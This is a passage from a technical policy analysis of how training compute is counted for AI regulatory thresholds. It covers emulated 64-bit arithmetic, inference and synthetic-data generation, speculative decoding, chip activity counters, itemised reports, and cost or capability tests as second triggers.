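Multiplying two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns takes 8.8 × 10^12 operations by the usual formula. If the chip emulates this multiplication with 37 products in a shorter number format, it executes 3.3 × 10^14 operations to get the same result to 64-bit accuracy. The increase depends on the format and the version of the scheme. The last column of the table shows how many operations, counted by the usual formula, a run of 64-bit matrix products could include before the executed operations reached 10^25.

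| Method | Products | Usual count at which executed operations reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit units | 1 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit integers, 7 slices | 28 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| 8-bit floating-point, remainders | 37 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| 4-bit floating-point, remainders | 75 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 8-bit floating-point, 11 slices | 121 | 8.3 × 10^22 |
| 4-bit floating-point, 15 parts | 225 | 4.4 × 10^22 |

Emulation changes the count more than any of the other cases. Full recomputation adds a third to the operations executed, while emulation multiplies them by 28 to 225. The rule of equal counting does not adjust for this, because it gives an 8-bit operation the same weight as a 64-bit operation, even when 37 8-bit operations replace a single 64-bit one. A count of model FLOP avoids the problem because the model's mathematics requires only one product.

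A developer may not know how many products the chip executed. NVIDIA added this kind of emulation to cuBLAS, its standard library of matrix programs, in October 2025, according to Matsuoka's companion paper, *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026). The library can automatically choose the number of slices needed to guarantee a certain accuracy. That number depends partly on the range of values in the matrices, so the number of products executed can change with the data.

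NVIDIA's specifications for Rubin, its next chip, list about 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second on its own 64-bit units and about 200 trillion with emulation. Its 8-bit peak is 17,500 trillion. Dividing that by 37 gives a theoretical limit of 473 trillion for emulation, but Matsuoka calculates that large matrices would reach only about half of it because converting them into remainders takes so long. If a developer applied the European hardware formula with the 8-bit peak and a matching utilisation, the count would include all 37 products, whereas using the emulated 64-bit peak would include only one.

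Developers rarely use 64-bit arithmetic to train language models. NVIDIA's and DeepSeek's programs use 32-bit numbers for the most sensitive steps and shorter ones for nearly everything else, so the Ozaki scheme has almost no effect on the operation counts of today's frontier models.

This could matter for scientific models. Matsuoka lists particle physics, fluid dynamics, climate research and seismic imaging among the fields that depend on 64-bit numbers. Most of this work is simulation rather than training, but a developer can train a neural network as part of a simulation, or on data from one. If the developer kept those data private, the simulation might count under the Commission's rule on generating training data. A simulation with 3 × 10^23 64-bit operations in matrix products would then add 3 × 10^23 operations to the total, or 1.1 × 10^25 if all 37 products used in the emulation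 are counted. The lower US threshold for models trained on biological data, 10^23, would have been even easier to exceed, but it ended with the Executive Order.

Emulation could also affect 8-bit integer training. On the B300, NVIDIA cut the 8-bit integer rate to about one thirtieth of the 8-bit floating-point rate. Hayashi and colleagues show that nine 4-bit floating-point products can reproduce an 8-bit integer product exactly. The B300's peak 4-bit floating-point rate is about 90 times its peak 8-bit integer rate, so emulation could be up to ten times as fast as the integer units.

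The model discussed earlier was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, 97% of them on 8-bit integers. The EU's AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, so under a literal reading the model's count was 6 × 10^24. If the developer ran the same training on B300s in this way, the integer products would become 1.7 × 10^27 floating-point operations. The literal count would rise almost 300-fold, from below the threshold to far above it, though the finished model would be the same. A developer starting a new run would probably choose 8-bit floating-point numbers instead, which the B300 handles quickly without emulation.

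## Generating text: how inference is counted

The counts so far mostly cover text that already exists when training starts. Developers now also have models write much of the text used for training, which takes operations too. Training therefore uses inference, or running a model, in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to problems, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also train models on synthetic data, which models generate in advance.

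Generating a token takes a forward pass of about 2N operations. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore counts 8N operations for each token in reinforcement learning, 2N to generate it and 6N to train on it. A developer who used the 6ND formula would leave out the operations for generation. For a run of only reinforcement learning, the true count would be 33% above the reported one, just outside the European margin of 30%.

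The European annex could also lead to overcounting, because its formula multiplies the operations in a combined forward and backward pass by the number of forward passes. In reinforcement learning, each token goes through two forward passes and one backward pass. Taken literally, the formula gives 12N operations per token, which is 50% more than the correct 8N.

### Which generated text counts in Europe

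If a provider trains a model on synthetic data that is not public, the European Commission wants the count to include the forward passes that generated the data, even for samples the provider discarded. In its example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The forward passes for all 100 count, because the provider needed all 100 samples to find the best 10.

This rule can make generation the largest part of the count. The table assumes that one model generates the samples and then trains on the ones the provider keeps.

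| Samples generated for each one kept | Operations per training token | Share from generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8N | 25% |
| 4 | 14N | 57% |
| 10 | 26N | 77% |
| 100 | 206N | 97% |

The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. The count includes discarded samples but not failed experiments in generating data.

The development of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how large these exemptions can be. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, 91 to 93% of which went into development rather than the final runs. The developers also used about 4.9 million hours on AMD chips to generate synthetic data. The institute publishes its training data, so it could probably leave most of those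 hours out of a European count. A company that kept identical data private would have to include the operations used to generate it.

The rule of counting all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For a model without systemic risk, only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates" counts. Generating a data set in advance arguably doesn't meet that description, so the same model's count could be lower for the 10^23 threshold than for the 10^25 threshold.

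Erben and colleagues advised against counting reusable synthetic data. A developer can store it and train other models on it, so they consider generating it closer to collecting a data set than to training. They would count generated data only if it depends on the current state of the model, as in reinforcement learning. They also argue that the compute used to produce a sample varies too much to measure consistently, since a developer may keep one sample in ten or one in a hundred. That is a good argument for data bought from someone else, but a developer who generated the data can record how many tokens the model wrote.

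Scoring the answers also takes operations. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the compute for reinforcement learning into generating answers, updating the model and evaluating rewards, and calls a single total "under-specified". The Commission exempts training a reward model, which scores answers, but doesn't mention running one. The forward passes of a running reward model should count under the Commission's general rule, because the scores contribute to the trained model's capabilities. If the reward model is as large as the model being trained and reads every answer once, it adds another 2N operations per token.

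### How much of training is now generation

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a reasoning model from early 2025, took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reinforcement learning can't keep growing that fast for long, because it would soon need more chips than anyone has.

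For some models, later training now takes more compute than pre-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold for this coding model, so that post-training used more compute than pre-training the base model. For Composer 2.5, Cursor says additional training and reinforcement learning took 85% of the compute. Each model started from an existing base model, and the figures don't separate the compute used to generate text from the compute used to learn from it.

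Generating synthetic data can also take a large share of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, though it considers this a relatively extreme case. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned by playing against itself, is a much more extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search for each move took 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on that move took 10^11, so more than 99% of the operations were inference.

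A task's share of chip-hours or energy can differ greatly from its share of operations. Morrison and colleagues found that generation took 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to Olmo 3 32B Think, the family's larger reasoning model. If the developers had trained once on every token the model generated, generation would have accounted for only 25% of the operations. The gap arises because chips generate text very inefficiently.

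### Reading the prompt and producing tokens

Generation has two phases. In the prompt phase, the model processes its instructions. All of their tokens are available at once, so a chip can fetch a block of parameters from memory and use it for thousands of tokens before fetching the next, which keeps the matrix units busy.

In the token phase, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to fetch all the parameters again, and it does only two operations with each parameter.

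Suppose the reference model runs in 16-bit numbers on 16 H100s. Its parameters take up 810 gigabytes, and the chips together read 53.6 terabytes per second, so reading every parameter once takes 15 milliseconds. The 8.1 × 10^11 operations for one token would take 0.05 milliseconds at the chips' peak rate. The matrix units therefore work about 0.3% of the time and wait for memory the rest.

Chips reach higher utilisation when they write several answers at once, because each parameter they fetch is then used for all of them. With 16 answers, utilisation rises to about 5%. Memory limits the number of answers, because the program stores the rows of the K and V matrices for all earlier tokens in each answer to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the attention cache or KV cache, takes about half a megabyte per token in the reference model, or 5.2 gigabytes for an answer of 10,000 tokens.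 The 16 chips have room for about 90 such answers, which limits utilisation to about 20%.

Answers also differ in length. If a program waits for the longest answer in a group before it starts the next group, much of the chip's capacity goes unused. The Olmo 3 developers replaced finished answers with new ones, which Morrison and colleagues estimate prevented 54% waste.

These limits are consistent with the assumptions in Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. To convert operations into cost, they assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training and 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives 1 to 10% for reinforcement learning. This discrepancy alone could change an estimate based on chip-hours severalfold.

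### How far peak rate times time exceeds the model count

Suppose the reference model generates a trillion tokens for its own training. At 2N operations per token, this takes 8.1 × 10^23 operations, or 2% of the reference run. At 5% utilisation, it takes about 4.5 million H100-hours.

| Method of counting the same trillion tokens | Operations |
|---|---|
| Model count, 2N per token | 8.1 × 10^23 |
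| Chip-hours at the utilisation achieved, 5% | 8.1 × 10^23 |
| Chip-hours at a typical training utilisation, 40% | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| Chip-hours at the full peak rate | 1.6 × 10^25 |

The last figure exceeds the European threshold without any pre-training. Multiplying peak rate by time overstates the operation count 20-fold here, compared with nearly threefold for the reference pre-training run. Using that run's 40% utilization in the hardware formula still overstates the count eightfold.

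The gap can be even wider in practice. Olmo 3 32B Think's post-training took 96,561 H100-hours, enough for 3.4 × 10^23 operations at the 16-bit peak rate. According to Morrison and colleagues, the chips that updated the model processed about 18.7 billion tokens. At 8N operations per token, that is 4.8 × 10^21 operations, about 70 times fewer. The true operation count is somewhat higher, because the hours include another training stage and the model may have generated answers that the developers didn't train on. Even if it generated ten answers for each one used, the gap would be more than 20-fold.

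Low utilisation during generation explains only part of this. The developers used separate chips for generating answers and for updating the model. The chips for updating the model sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers that averaged over 10,000 tokens.

The choice between counting chip-hours and counting operations also affects claims about how large reinforcement learning has become. If generation runs at 5% utilisation and all other training at 40%, reinforcement learning with only 36% as many operations as pre-training takes the same number of chip-hours. If Cursor compared chip-hours, its post-training may still have used fewer operations than pre-training.

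### Storing or recomputing the attention cache

A program that runs out of memory can discard an answer's attention cache and recompute it later from the text so far. If it does this once, halfway through a 10,000-token answer, it must process 5,000 tokens again. This raises the operation count for the answer by 50%, excluding the attention products.

Agents can need far more recomputation. Suppose a model in training works on a programming task in 50 steps, and each step adds 1,000 tokens of text and test results. If the software running the model keeps the cache, it processes 50,000 tokens. If it discards the cache while each test runs and reprocesses all the earlier text at the next step, it processes 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 50,000. The total is 1.275 million tokens, which takes about 25 times as many operations for the same text.

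The time rises much less, because rereading is prompt-phase work. If half the new tokens at each step come from the model, and utilisation is 50% when reading and 5% when writing, the task takes a little over five times as long. Developers have good reason to store the cache, so few tasks should come near this extreme. But whether they store it depends on how much memory is free at the time, so two runs of the same training program could differ.

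A similar choice arises when several answers share a prompt. If a 1,000-token prompt gets eight answers of 1,000 tokens each, a program can process the prompt once, for a total of 9,000 tokens, or once per answer, for a total of 16,000.

The Commission's exemption for "recomputation of activations to save memory" appears to cover recomputing a discarded attention cache, since the rows of K and V are activations. But the Commission probably had the backward pass in mind, and the guidelines don't mention the cache.

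The wording fits less well when the parameters change in the middle of an answer. The Olmo 3 developers updated the model while it was still generating text, so part of the cache had been computed with older parameters. A program can keep using that cache or recompute it with the new parameters. Recomputing it doesn't save memory and can slightly change the rest of the answer, so a provider would have a weaker case for leaving those operations out of the count.

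### Draft tokens

Speculative decoding uses time when the matrix units would otherwise be idle. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Checking five tokens takes little longer than producing one, because the chip fetches the parameters only once for all five. The large model accepts the predicted tokens up to the first one it rejects, which it replaces with its own. With the right acceptance rule, the output has the same statistical distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

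The operations for rejected guesses are extra work. If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the draft model makes k guesses, a pass produces on average

1 + a + a² + … + a^k tokens

but the large model processes k + 1. The table shows the result for four guesses, without the draft model's own operations.

| Chance that the model accepts a guess | Tokens produced per pass | Extra operations in the large model |
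|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.1 | 22% |
| 80% | 3.4 | 49% |
| 60% | 2.3 | 117% |

DeepSeek-V3 uses a small extra module to guess one additional token at each step. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the main model accepts 85 to 90% of these guesses and generates text 1.8 times as fast. By the formula above, the main model executes 5 to 8% more operations for the same text, while a count based on peak rate and time falls by 44%.

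In reinforcement learning, generation is only a quarter of the 8N, so an acceptance rate of 80% with four guesses would raise the executed total by 12%. It is unclear whether a European provider should include these extra operations. The guidelines count the forward passes used to generate data, "including discarded data", which could cover rejected guesses. But the Commission's reason for counting discarded samples is that they were necessary to find the good ones. Rejected guesses aren't necessary, since the model could have generated the same text without them. That makes 2N per token the better reading, though a provider could defend either.

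### Different chips for the two phases

The two phases strain different parts of a chip, so operators increasingly run them on separate chips. In September 2025, NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for the prompt phase. It has a high matrix rate but cheaper, slower memory than the standard Rubin, which handles the token phase.

After processing the prompt, the first chip sends the attention cache to the second. For a 10,000-token prompt on the reference model, the cache is 5.2 gigabytes and takes about 0.1 seconds to send over a 400-gigabit network link. Recomputing it would take 16 H100s about a second at half their peak rate. An operator would therefore normally send the cache, which keeps the operation count the same as on a single type of chip. Recomputing it on the second chip would double the prompt's operations.

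The split increases the error that the European hardware formula makes when different chips run at different utilisations. Suppose a developer processes prompts on 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 30,000 trillion operations per second, at 50% utilisation, and generates tokens on another 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 50,000 trillion, at 3%. The two groups together execute 16.5 million trillion operations per second. With the average peak of 40,000 trillion and the average utilisation of 26.5%, the formula gives 21.2 million trillion, which is 28% too high. Applying the formula to each group separately avoids the error.

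### Limits on inference and on speed

The compute thresholds in the AI Act and in the Californian and New York laws apply to training, not to the inference a model does for users after release. California's law counts reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether this includes generating the answers, so it can be read as counting either 6N or 8N operations per token.

Erben and colleagues consider inference after release outside the purpose of a threshold for developers, because the companies and people who use a model decide how much inference to run. Excluding it leaves a gap, since a smaller model can match a larger one by using more operations on each answer. They acknowledge that a combined measure of training and inference could be useful in some contexts.

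The revoked Executive Order 14110 came closest to a limit on capacity. It required companies to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, but didn't specify a number format. The threshold equals about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak rate, or 51,000 at their 8-bit peak.

Some proposed international agreements would restrict speed directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify compute thresholds. Three of those four limit processing speed or post-training: Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and a draft agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues.

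| Proposal | Licence or monitoring required above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 10^23 FLOP of post-training |

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison gives no number format for these speeds and no rule for combining the units inside a chip. The choice of format would make a large difference, since a limit of 10^17 FLOP/s allows 44 B200s at their 16-bit peak rate but only 11 at their 4-bit peak. Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s avoids this problem for H100s, but an inspector would still need a way to convert counts of other chips into H100 equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten mention Total Processing Performance, the American export measure, as another possible metric. It would reduce the effect of the format, because it multiplies each rate by the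 number of bits.

A limit on FLOP/s also does little to limit text generation, because generating tokens depends mainly on memory bandwidth. Groq's LPU, a design that NVIDIA has licensed, keeps its data in on-chip memory and can read about 150 terabytes per second, 45 times as much as an H100. A cluster of such chips could stay below a FLOP/s limit and still generate text faster than a cluster of H100s with the same peak FLOP/s.

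Whether Olmo 3 32B Think was legal under the proposed ban on post-training above 10^23 operations would depend on the counting method. At 8N operations per token, its post-training comes to about 5 × 10^21 operations, a twentieth of the limit. If an inspector multiplies chip-hours by the chips' peak rate, the total is more than three times the limit.

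## How much the ambiguity matters and how it could be reduced

The counting choices in the previous sections change a run's operation count by anything from 0.01% to more than a hundredfold. How much this matters depends on the size of the error, how close a run is to a threshold, and what the threshold is for.

### Three views of the problem

Heim and Koessler consider the exact counting method "not critical", because the compute of the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth since 2020 slightly higher, at fivefold a year, and Epoch AI gives a range of four- to sixfold. At fivefold growth, a counting error by a factor of f equals 12 × ln f / ln 5 months of growth. The table applies this formula to the cases in earlier sections.

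| Counting choice | Factor | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of softmax's exponentials in software, reference run | 1.0001 | half an hour |
| Attention products with the full score table, reference run | 1.15 | 1 month |
| The European margin | 1.3 | 2 months |
| Full recomputation | 1.33 | 2 months |
| Typical gap between the two European methods | 1.4 | 2.5 months |
| Peak rate times time, reference run | 2.9 | 8 months |
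| Peak rate times time, generating text at 5% utilisation | 20 | 22 months |
| Emulating each 64-bit product with 37 short ones | 37 | 27 months |

For the first five rows, Heim and Koessler are right that the error hardly affects the trend. The last three errors are too large to ignore, but a developer can avoid them by counting only the operations that the model requires.

Their argument would also hold if training compute grew more slowly. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year, and expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. If runs stopped lengthening, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and a 30% error would equal two and a half months of growth. Epoch AI also expects that growth at the leading companies could eventually depend on global chip production. If training compute grew only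 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly chip sales do now, the same error would equal three and a half months of growth.

However, the fivefold rate applies only to the five largest models at any time. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 50 times the European threshold. A developer just below 10^25 is therefore far from the frontier and may stay near the threshold for years. Heim and Koessler's argument works better for a threshold close to the largest training runs.

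Casper and colleagues worry more about developers moving work into categories that don't count than about the trend. They quote Jón Danielsson's warning that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes". They also cite researchers, including Sara Hooker, who have pointed out that it is still unclear which activities to include.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's criticism lacks nuance about what a threshold is for, since they want it only as a first filter. That is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure of risk, but it doesn't address the complaint about gaming, because a filter is of little use if developers can easily avoid it.

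No developer would rewrite its attention program to lower its operation count by 0.05%. Gaming is a much greater risk with rules about which activities count, such as an exemption for teacher models, than with rules about which circuit does the arithmetic.

In an article written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that even a perfect operation count would be a poor guide to capability. Its main example is OpenAI's o1, which it believes is GPT-4o with extra reasoning training. On a set of difficult science questions, o1 at its high setting scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%. Part of the improvement came from using more compute to answer each question, but the extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capability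 and took 3% as much compute to train.

Heim and Koessler cite similar evidence. By one estimate, improvements made after pre-training can improve capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. An activity that hardly changes the count can thus matter more for capability than any of the first six rows in the table.

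Epoch AI is probably right that this is the largest distortion, but better counting can't remove it. According to the article, compute thresholds are still useful because the most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers that use the most compute. Those developers will need to know how to count their operations.

### How many models are near a threshold

Using data from mid-2025, Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations and gives figures for 25 of them. Six of those 25 are between 1.0 and 1.3 × 10^25, and nine are between 1.0 and 2.0 × 10^25. None is within 30% of 10^26, but five are within a factor of two. Epoch AI doesn't give figures for models below 10^25, though it mentions another 22 that are probably below that threshold but might exceed it.

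*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecast that helps fill this gap, examines how developers divide their total training compute among models of different sizes. It finds that models ten times as large receive about ten times as much compute in total. Each of those models also takes ten times as much, so the number of models is roughly the same in each tenfold range, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, up to the largest run.

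Kumar and Manning expect developers to release about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. On a logarithmic scale, the band from 0.7 to 1.3 times a threshold covers 27% of a tenfold range, and the band from half to double covers 60%. These figures give the estimates in the last column.

| Distance from threshold | Known models near 10^25 (above only) | Known models near 10^26 (both sides) | Expected new models a year near either threshold (both sides) |
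|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30% | 6 | 0 | about 4 |
| Within a factor of two | 9 | 5 | about 9 |

The estimates are rough. Kumar and Manning's 90% range is 6 to 35 models a year near the frontier, which would put 2 to 9 within 30% of each threshold. Their data also leave out many smaller models, so the number near 10^25 could be higher. But some of these models will never be on the European market or come under American state law.

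The figures for individual models are also uncertain. Inflection-2.5's developer said the model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. By Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations, below the European threshold. Epoch AI lists the model at 1.0 × 10^25 because it outperforms an earlier model trained with that amount. In Epoch AI's wider database, even a record labelled "Confident" is accurate only to within a factor of three. Outsiders therefore usually can't tell whether a model is within 30% of a threshold.

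Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the American threshold of 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across its scenarios), and more than 200 by 2030. Most will be well above the threshold, so their developers won't need a precise count.

Moving a threshold wouldn't avoid borderline cases. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on fewer models. But if models are spread evenly, about as many new ones each year will be close to 10^26 as to 10^25. They also consider a threshold that stays at a tenth of the largest known run. This would keep the number of models above it fairly steady, but if two methods of counting that run's operations differed by a factor of 1.4, the threshold for every other developer would differ by the same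 factor.

### What a provider near the threshold gains

In Europe, the provider of an open model gains the most from staying below 10^25 operations. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, explains that below the threshold this provider only has to follow copyright rules and publish a summary of its training data. If the model has systemic risk, the provider also has to prepare technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, test it, report serious incidents and protect it from attack. The provider of a closed model has to prepare the documentation and inform those companies even below the threshold.

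A provider slightly above the threshold can avoid these duties by training for less time, so it doesn't need to find a favorable way of counting operations. Suppose it plans to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 21.7 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Cutting the data to 16.7 trillion tokens would reduce the count to 10^25. By the formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, the loss would rise by only about 0.3%, and at Heim and Koessler's prices the provider would save about $2 million.

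Starting from 2 × 10^25, the same approach would raise the loss by about 0.8%. The incentive to find a favourable counting method is therefore stronger for runs further above the threshold, where a 30% difference isn't enough to avoid the duties. The benefit is also uncertain, because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

### Clearer definitions

A regulator could remove most of the ambiguity by counting operations from the model's mathematics. Each matrix product the model requires would count as 2mnk operations, however the chip computes it. Recomputation, padding, emulation and the choice of execution unit would then not change the count. The American note to entry 4E091 came close to such a rule, but it didn't say which operations were relevant.

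The main objection is that someone would have to extend the rules to each new training method. Suppose a developer adds image input to a language model with 100 billion parameters by training on a trillion tokens, changing only 10 billion of the parameters and freezing the rest. The 6ND formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter instead of six, because the chip doesn't calculate how to change it, for a total of 4.2 × 10^23. If all the frozen layers come before the layers being trained, the chip also doesn't need to pass an error signal back through them. Each frozen parameter then takes only two operations per token, for a total of 2.4 × 10^23.

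A reference count also requires the number of parameters and tokens, which many developers keep secret. They could give the figures to a regulator in confidence, but a cloud provider couldn't check them from its own records.

A published table of operation counts would settle smaller questions, such as whether an exponential counts as one operation or twelve. The objection is that this would barely change the total. In the measurements by Ivanov and colleagues, everything except matrix products made up 0.2% of the operations, so even counting each of those as ten would add only about 2%. It would be simpler to leave out everything except matrix products. A table would be more useful for unusual arithmetic, where it could specify that a 64-bit multiplication counts once even if the chip emulates it with 37 shorter ones, and that an integer multiply-accumulate counts as two operations.

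A regulator could require developers who use the hardware method to measure utilisation against the same peak rate they use in the formula. A developer would report, for example, "40% of 989 trillion FLOP/s, 16-bit, dense, matrix units", with a separate line for each chip type, number format and phase of training. This would prevent the factor-of-two errors that come from mixing 8-bit and 16-bit peaks, and would add almost no work for developers.

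This remedy provides no new evidence if the developer calculated utilisation from the model's architecture. The developer could just as well report the achieved rate, here about 396 trillion FLOP/s, and state which operations it includes.

### Two estimates and itemised reports

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both an architecture estimate and a hardware estimate, and would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That test is very loose, because the two methods normally differ by at most a factor of two. A provider with a hardware estimate of 5 × 10^25 could report an architecture estimate of 6 × 10^24 and pass.

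A stricter rule would use the higher estimate until the provider explains the difference. If the estimates differ by the typical factor of 1.4, a run with a lower estimate of about 7.2 × 10^24 operations would then exceed the European threshold. Some providers would have to do extra work because of a legitimate difference between methods, but that is a smaller problem than missing a run.

The more serious objection is that the estimates may not be independent. Erben and colleagues suggest two outside sources: the energy used in training, from which a regulator could estimate chip-hours, and the cloud company that rented out the chips. Both give only an upper limit on the number of operations unless the regulator also knows the utilisation. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, a provider can divide its work among several cloud companies, and some providers own their data centres.

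Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This could cause false alarms near a threshold. When Epoch AI tested estimating compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 operations, but the actual figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports, similar to a company's financial accounts. A developer would list each activity, explain how it estimated the operations, and justify anything it left out. The table shows what such a report might contain for an imaginary developer, in units of 10^24 operations.

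| Activity | Operations | Included in the European count |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 6ND | 7.8 | Yes |
| Attention products | 0.6 | Yes |
| Generating private training data | 0.9 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.4 | Yes |
| Recomputation | 2.6 | No |
| Failed experiments | 3.0 | No |

The European total is 9.7, just below the threshold, while the total of all six rows is 15.3. A single figure of 9.7 × 10^24 would not show how much the result depends on the exclusions or which estimates are worth checking. For example, if generating the private data had taken 1.3 instead of 0.9, the run would be above the threshold. Regulators with different rules could also use the same report, because each could add up the rows that its own law includes.

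An itemised report doesn't settle which rows belong in the total, and researchers disagree about some of them. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers aren't discouraged from doing it. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety training often improves capabilities too. Casper and colleagues acknowledge this and would require developers to justify each exemption in a form an auditor can check.

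Erben and colleagues suggest that the reports give averages for the whole cluster. They say a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, so separate logs for every chip would be unmanageable.

### What chip activity counters can show

Many chips contain activity counters, small circuits that count events such as completed instructions or cycles in which a unit was busy. An auditor could use them to check a developer's figures, but how much they reveal depends on the type of unit.

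| Unit | What counters can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | How long the units were busy and, on some chips, in which number format | Whether a product was new, repeated, padding or part of an emulated multiplication |
| General-purpose units | How many instructions of each broad type they executed | Whether a multiplication belonged to the model, a parameter update or a software exponential |
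| Special function units | How many instructions they executed | What the results were for, and how many exponentials other units computed |

If a program moves a quarter of the exponentials in the earlier attention block to the general-purpose units, the special function counter for the forward pass falls from 16,384 to 12,288, and the general-purpose counter rises by about 37,000 instructions. An auditor comparing these counters could think the model had changed. The matrix counters stay the same, so they are the most useful for checking training compute.

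Even a perfect matrix counter measures hardware FLOP rather than model FLOP, so the auditor would need the developer to explain which operations, if any, were repeated before subtracting them. The reading is still useful as an upper limit on model FLOP, because a developer can't normally train a model with fewer operations than its mathematics requires. Strassen's method and hardware that skips zeros are exceptions.

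Counters also don't show whether an operation was part of training, because they record a matrix product the same way whether the chip is training a model, generating data or answering a customer. The operator usually controls the software that reads the counters, so an auditor who doesn't trust the operator needs some protection against false readings.

Proposals for international AI agreements include other ways to check what chips are doing. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include both verification mechanisms on the chip and measurements outside it, such as power use and network traffic. Three also include rerunning declared workloads. An auditor could repeat a short part of the training from a saved copy of the model and check that the result matches the next saved copy. This would test the claimed model and data directly, whichever units did the arithmetic. But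 small differences, such as in the last digit of an exponential computed in software, can build up during a rerun, so the auditor would have to allow some tolerance or use the same chip and program.

### A second trigger

Casper and colleagues recommend a separate cost threshold alongside the compute threshold, so that a developer who exceeds either one has the additional duties. The two measures can differ greatly. For example, text written by a model takes a lot of compute but costs less than text written by people, which takes none. A developer that buys answers from another company's model may not know how many operations they took, but it can find the cost on its invoice.

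Cost depends on chip-hours, however, so a cost threshold brings back some of the ambiguity that a reference count removes. At $1.80 per H100-hour, generating a trillion tokens with the reference model at 5% utilisation would cost about $8 million. That is more than Heim and Koessler's cost estimate for a training run of 10^25 operations, although the generation takes less than a tenth as many operations. A faster program would generate the same text at a lower cost.

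A regulator would have to update a cost threshold regularly, because chip prices and performance change. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, so after five years at that rate a fixed sum would buy more than seven times as many operations. The regulator would also have to put a price on chips that a developer owns, and a developer could leave activities out of its costs as easily as out of its operation count.

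Capability tests would address Epoch AI's objection that compute no longer tracks capability closely. A model that scored above a set level on tests of dangerous abilities would come under the rules even if its operation count was low. Heim and Koessler consider such tests a better measure of risk than compute and recommend using the two together. They also suggest using the number of users to identify widely used models.

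The main drawback of capability tests is timing, because most of them need a finished model. They also take more time and expertise than calculating compute, and developers and regulators would have to agree on which tests to use and what score counts as dangerous. They therefore work better as a second trigger than as a replacement for the compute threshold.

### Work on a standard

In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that no standard method existed for measuring training compute across different kinds of model and training. Casper and colleagues knew of only one published set of guidelines, the Frontier Model Forum's, and called on others to turn their principles into concrete standards. The Commission's annex has since added a second set, for Europe, but by October 2026 the Commission had not requested a technical standard for general-purpose models. It is unclear whether a standards body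 elsewhere has started work on one.
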